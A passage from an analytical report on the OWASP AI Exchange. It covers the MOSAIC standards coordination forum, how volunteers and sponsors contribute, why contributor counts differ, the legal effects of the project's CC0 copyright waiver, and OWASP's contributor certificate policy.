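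The delay came partly from a misunderstanding about procedure and partly from a shortage of staff. Project leaders depend on OWASP to sign contracts because its rules don't let them do so themselves, however important their project is. The Board knew that projects needed more help. According to OWASP's *March 2026 Videoconference* (2026), Board members had just discussed projects that were raising and spending larger sums, and a planned Director of Corporate Relations whose work would include project support.

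The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, co-hosted the forum on 21 April in Arlington, Virginia. The participants agreed to form MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists the founding participants as OWASP, SANS, the Coalition for Secure AI, the US standards institute NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. They want to share what they are working on and agree on definitions of basic terms such as "safety", "security" and "risk". The Exchange contributed a shared taxonomy of terms and controls, built on OpenCRE.

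This is the clearest case of the Exchange bringing other organisations together, which was its stated purpose from the start. It is uncertain how much MOSAIC will achieve. SANS announced "the first collective collaboration of its kind" to the press, but van der Veer was more cautious with the Board. In his email of 7 May, *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, van der Veer (2026) wrote that MOSAIC was "not a collective" and had no identity of its own. He called it a lightweight platform that might end up as little more than a map of existing initiatives with some agreed terminology. At best, it would help many organisations to speak with "one voice".

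He also asked the Board to speed up approval of a GitHub repository for MOSAIC. More than two weeks had passed since the forum, and he didn't want another organisation to start a repository first. He argued that OWASP should host it because the Exchange had taken the initiative and OWASP had "built up a good name in AI security". Springett offered the Board's help with publicity and introductions, but told him setting up the project was a job for the staff.

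## Who can contribute, and what the copyright waiver allows

The project calls itself open. Anyone may propose a change to the text, but the maintainers decide whether to accept it. Anyone may also copy the text and do what they like with it without asking for approval.

### From the edit link to the published page

A reader who thinks the entry on model exfiltration leaves out a useful defence can click "Edit page" at the top of the page to reach the source text on GitHub, where they need a free account. GitHub gives them a "fork", their own editable copy of the project. They add their sentence there, click "Propose changes" and then "Create pull request", which asks the project to add the change to its own copy. OWASP AI Exchange tells newcomers that the maintainers will then review the request. The website is built from the GitHub text, so an accepted change doesn't have to wait for a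 new edition.

People who would rather not edit can post an idea on GitHub, write to the leadership team or join the public Slack channel, #project-ai-community. Contributions can be small. The hall of fame on the contribution page credits João Gomes Marques with one clause on tamper-evident logging and Flynn Koomen with the page's design.

The OWASP AI Exchange asks contributors to write for non-experts in AI security and to put clarity and completeness ahead of brevity. They shouldn't promote commercial tools, companies or individuals, and they should disclose in the pull request any affiliation with a tool or article they cite. Contributors who had material help from AI must label the work, stating what they used the AI for and how much, for example "first draft generated, then substantially rewritten".

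The affiliation rule helps reviewers more than readers of the finished page, who won't see the disclosure unless they look up the old pull request on GitHub.

### The authors' group and the leaders

Regular contributors can apply to join the authors, who have a closed Slack channel, #project-ai-authors. The project screens applicants and describes the group as "carefully selected experts". The contribution page doesn't list the selection criteria or who applies them.

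Closed channels are common in volunteer projects, and this one may be useful because standards committees restrict who can see their drafts. But outsiders can read only the pull requests and the resulting text, not the discussions in which the authors may already have settled the matter.

Anyone can propose content for the OWASP AI Exchange (in its words, "Anybody that wants to, can contribute"), but a much smaller group decides what is published. Van der Veer, Salhotra and Karimi form the leadership team, and others lead parts of the content. On the roadmap for the first half of 2026, Chris Cochran was responsible for agentic AI, and Yuvaraj Govindarajulu and van der Veer for matching the Exchange to other frameworks. Van der Veer also led the effort to bring research for the AI Act standard back into the guide.

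### What sponsors get

Companies can also sponsor the project. Under OWASP's Project Policy, a project may set sponsorship levels and offer benefits such as a logo on its home page, but the Foundation must process the payments. The Exchange has one gold sponsor, Straiker, which sells security for AI applications and agents. Its silver sponsors are Casco, which tests AI applications, and AI Security Academy, a training platform.

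The OWASP AI Exchange offers sponsors visibility, "collaboration" and "thought leadership". Collaboration means taking part in developing guidelines, standards and regulations, and thought leadership means contributing to "key insights on AI threats, risks, and controls". Visibility is an ordinary thing to sell, but the other two are odder because any volunteer can do both for free. The Exchange doesn't say on its sponsorship page whether sponsors get more access than volunteers, and it should, because its text goes to standards committees.

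There is no sign that a sponsor has bought a passage in the guide. Venkata Sai Kishore Modalavalasa, who works for the sponsor Straiker, has one of the longer credits in the hall of fame, for work on incident detection and extensive editing. But Straiker may just as well be paying for a project its staff already cared about, and the site lists both his employer and the sponsorship. The project is less careful in its table of training material, which includes paid courses from what appears to be the same AI Security Academy without mentioning that it is a sponsor. The table also includes many companies that don't sponsor the project, so a listing probably isn't a favour.

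### Why the contributor counts differ

The project and its founder have given very different figures for the number of people involved.

| Date | Number | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 35 | Experts whom van der Veer had assembled |
| July 2024 | 50 | Experts whom he was coordinating |
| December 2024 | 65 | Experts, on his slide about the project |
| January 2025 | 27 | Contributors to the GitHub repository |
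| February 2026 | 45 | Contributors to the GitHub repository |
| 2026 | Over 170 | Members of the authors' group |
| 2026 | 83 | People in the hall of fame |

The three figures for 2024 come from van der Veer's emails to the Board and his December slides. They seem to measure the size of the expert group, as does the figure of 170. An older version of the OWASP AI Exchange overview page has "over 70" in the same sentence, which fits a group that had 65 members at the end of 2024 and then grew quickly. All of these are the project's own counts, and it doesn't publish a membership list to check them against.

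GitHub's contributor count is narrower, covering only people whose changes are in the repository. OWASP's own project tracker listed 27 for the guide in January 2025. (The tracker's headline figure of 31 includes contributors to a second repository.) The figure of 45 is less certain because it comes from an unofficial mirror of OWASP's GitHub page. The GitHub count includes people who only fix the website's formatting, but not those who email a paragraph or comment on a draft if someone else enters the change.

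The hall of fame is a list of credits, and people can add themselves or correct their entries through GitHub. Even if everyone listed belongs to the authors' group, at least 87 authors have no entry. Some may have joined recently, some may have contributed without asking for credit, and some may only be reading the channel.

Work on the AI Act standard explains part of the gap between the hall of fame and GitHub. In the summer of 2026, volunteers reviewed the draft, prEN 18282. Seventeen people are credited for this, and for twelve of them, about one in seven of those in the hall of fame, it is the only contribution listed. Comments on a draft go to the committee that wrote it, so a reviewer could spend weeks on the work without changing the text of the Exchange.

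The 83 credits are the best guide to how many people have done something identifiable for the project. The GitHub count is closer to the number who have edited the text. The figure of "over 170" is a fair measure of how many experts the project can call on, but not of how many people wrote the guide.

### What CC0 gives away

Readers can reuse the Exchange freely because of CC0, a legal text from Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind many open licences. Authors who use CC0 try to give up their copyright altogether, whereas under an ordinary open licence they keep it and allow certain uses on certain conditions.

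Some countries don't let authors give up every right in their work, so Creative Commons wrote CC0 as a waiver with two fallbacks. Under the waiver, the author permanently abandons copyright and related rights worldwide and for every purpose, including advertising. Related rights include moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author, and rights in databases. If a court finds part of the waiver invalid, the author instead grants everyone a free, irrevocable and unconditional licence to use the work. If part of that licence also fails, the author promises not to use the remaining rights or sue anyone over them. A user should have much the same freedom in each case.

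The waiver doesn't cover patents or trademarks. If a contributor held a patent on a way of watermarking models, anyone could copy the Exchange's description of the method, but a company that built it might still need the patent holder's permission. OWASP forbids any use of its name or logo that suggests the Foundation endorses a company, its products or its training materials. A training firm can print and sell the whole guide, but it can't present it as an OWASP-approved course.

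The waiver is more generous than usual for OWASP, as the Exchange says only that credit "would be nice". OWASP's Project Policy calls for documents to carry a Creative Commons licence or an open licence from an international standards organisation. A common choice is CC BY-SA, which OWASP uses for the Top 10 for LLM applications. As Creative Commons' *Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 International* explains, users may copy, change and sell the work, but they must credit the source, link to the licence, say whether they made changes, and publish any adapted version under the same licence. The OWASP GenAI Security Project likewise asks for a reference and a link whenever a third party uses any of its material.

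### A paragraph in a paid standard

The difference matters most when the text goes into an official standard. For example, a committee might want its standard to include the Exchange's paragraph on how attackers copy a model by querying it. The committee's parent organisation would sell that standard with a copyright notice that forbids copying.

Under CC0, the committee can copy a paragraph from the Exchange into the standard without asking permission, paying, naming OWASP or marking its changes. Anyone else can still copy the original paragraph from the Exchange, despite the copyright notice on the standard.

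Under CC BY-SA, the committee would have to give credit and link to the licence. It also couldn't add legal terms that stop readers from doing what the licence allows, such as a ban on copying. Rewriting the paragraph wouldn't help, because the licence treats anything "derived from or based upon" the original as adapted material. Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation* confirms that whoever shares adapted material must put it under the same licence or a compatible one. Buyers could then copy the committee's version and pass it on for free. Lawyers might disagree about how much of the surrounding standard this would affect, but an organisation that earns part of its income from selling standards would probably not want to take the risk.

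The committee could ask for separate permission instead, but OWASP might not be able to grant it. Contributors to OWASP projects normally keep the copyright in what they write, so the committee might have to find everyone who had worked on the paragraph.

The waiver gives OWASP an easy route into the standards, which suits a project chartered to drive standards without setting one. In return, OWASP gives up any right to credit, which is one reason outsiders can't easily check how much of ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 came from the Exchange. It also gives up any claim to improvements, so if the committee rewrites a paragraph from the Exchange more clearly, the Exchange can't copy the new version back without permission, and volunteers may have to pay to read it. The roadmap's plan to bring AI Act work back into the guide concerns the group's own research, which it can reuse freely.

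For this project the exchange seems worth it. Share-alike terms would protect the text from the very use for which its authors wrote it.

### Whose rights are waived

Ownership complicates the waiver because people can only give up rights they have. OWASP said in its 2014 project handbook that it didn't require contributors to transfer ownership and that they owned their contributions. In the appendix, OWASP added that contributors must either all agree on the licence or assign their copyright to someone who can choose it.

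The Exchange credits its text to "The AI security community", which isn't a legal person, so the waiver has to come from the individual contributors. It is reasonable to presume that most of them agreed to it by sending text to a project that openly uses CC0, but this is less safe where the contributor didn't own the text. Many people in the hall of fame work for large companies, and in many countries an employer owns what its staff write as part of their job. Software Improvement Group's threat model is a simpler case, because the company itself donated it.

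CC0 leaves this risk with the user, because the person who applies it does not guarantee that they own the work and takes no responsibility for clearing other people's rights. The risk is small for a company that quotes a few paragraphs in an internal manual, but a publisher that wants to sell the whole guide has more reason to ask where the text came from.

The project could also state its terms more clearly. Under the Project Policy, a project should put its licence in a LICENSE file on GitHub. The February 2026 mirror has no licence entry in the sidebar, where GitHub normally displays one, so the file may be missing. The footer of OWASP AI Exchange's *Content*, a page of links to the guide's chapters, reads "Copyright © owasp.org 2026. All Rights Reserved." This is probably left over from the website's template, and it can't undo an irrevocable waiver. But it contradicts what the project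 tells its readers, and a cautious company lawyer might advise against reusing the material because of it.

No licence statement from the 2022 guide has been found. The undated charter specifies CC0, and in May 2024 van der Veer described the content to the Board as free of copyright and attribution. If the guide started under CC BY-SA, as many OWASP documents do, its early contributors would have had to agree to the change before the Exchange could release their text under CC0.

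### The contributor certificate

Many open-source projects deal with the ownership problem by asking contributors to confirm that they have the right to submit their work. OWASP once had a form for this, the *Contributor License Agreement*, which contributors were to send in by fax. According to a July 2017 note on the agreement, no one was using it.

Andrew van der Stock (2025) raised the matter again that May in *Travel and policies are avaialble for public review*. A Board member had asked whether OWASP needed a policy on responsible use of AI. Van der Stock answered that it needed a more comprehensive project policy, with either a contributor agreement or a Developer Certificate of Origin, a short declaration that the contributor is entitled to submit the work. He also wanted contributors to check AI-generated text for plagiarism and falsehoods, and OWASP to review its preferred licences.

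OWASP has adopted at least the certificate, which its current Project Policy requires of every project that doesn't already have a suitable agreement of its own. It is unclear when this requirement began, because the policy gives only its original adoption date of September 2021. Van der Stock wrote in 2025 as if the rule didn't exist yet, so it may have been added after that. Neither the Exchange's contribution guidelines nor the instructions under its edit link mention the certificate. Unless the project collects the declaration somewhere else, it isn't following the rule that would most strengthen its waiver.

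The wider revision was unfinished in the summer of 2026. OWASP's *February 2026 Agenda/Minutes* (2026) lists a new AI policy among the priorities and gives lower priority to adding language on AI to the Project Policy. In April, Van der Stock (2026) still called the AI policy "forthcoming" in *Pre-reading materials ready for Board meeting*. In June, the Board discussed finishing its rules for community review of policies, which would "unlock broader policy review work", according to OWASP's *June Private Board Meetings 2026* (2026). The reviews were still going on in July, and the Project Committee had nothing to report that month. OWASP's *July 2026 Videoconference* (2026) quotes Björn Kimminich as explaining that the committee was "more or less asleep right now".
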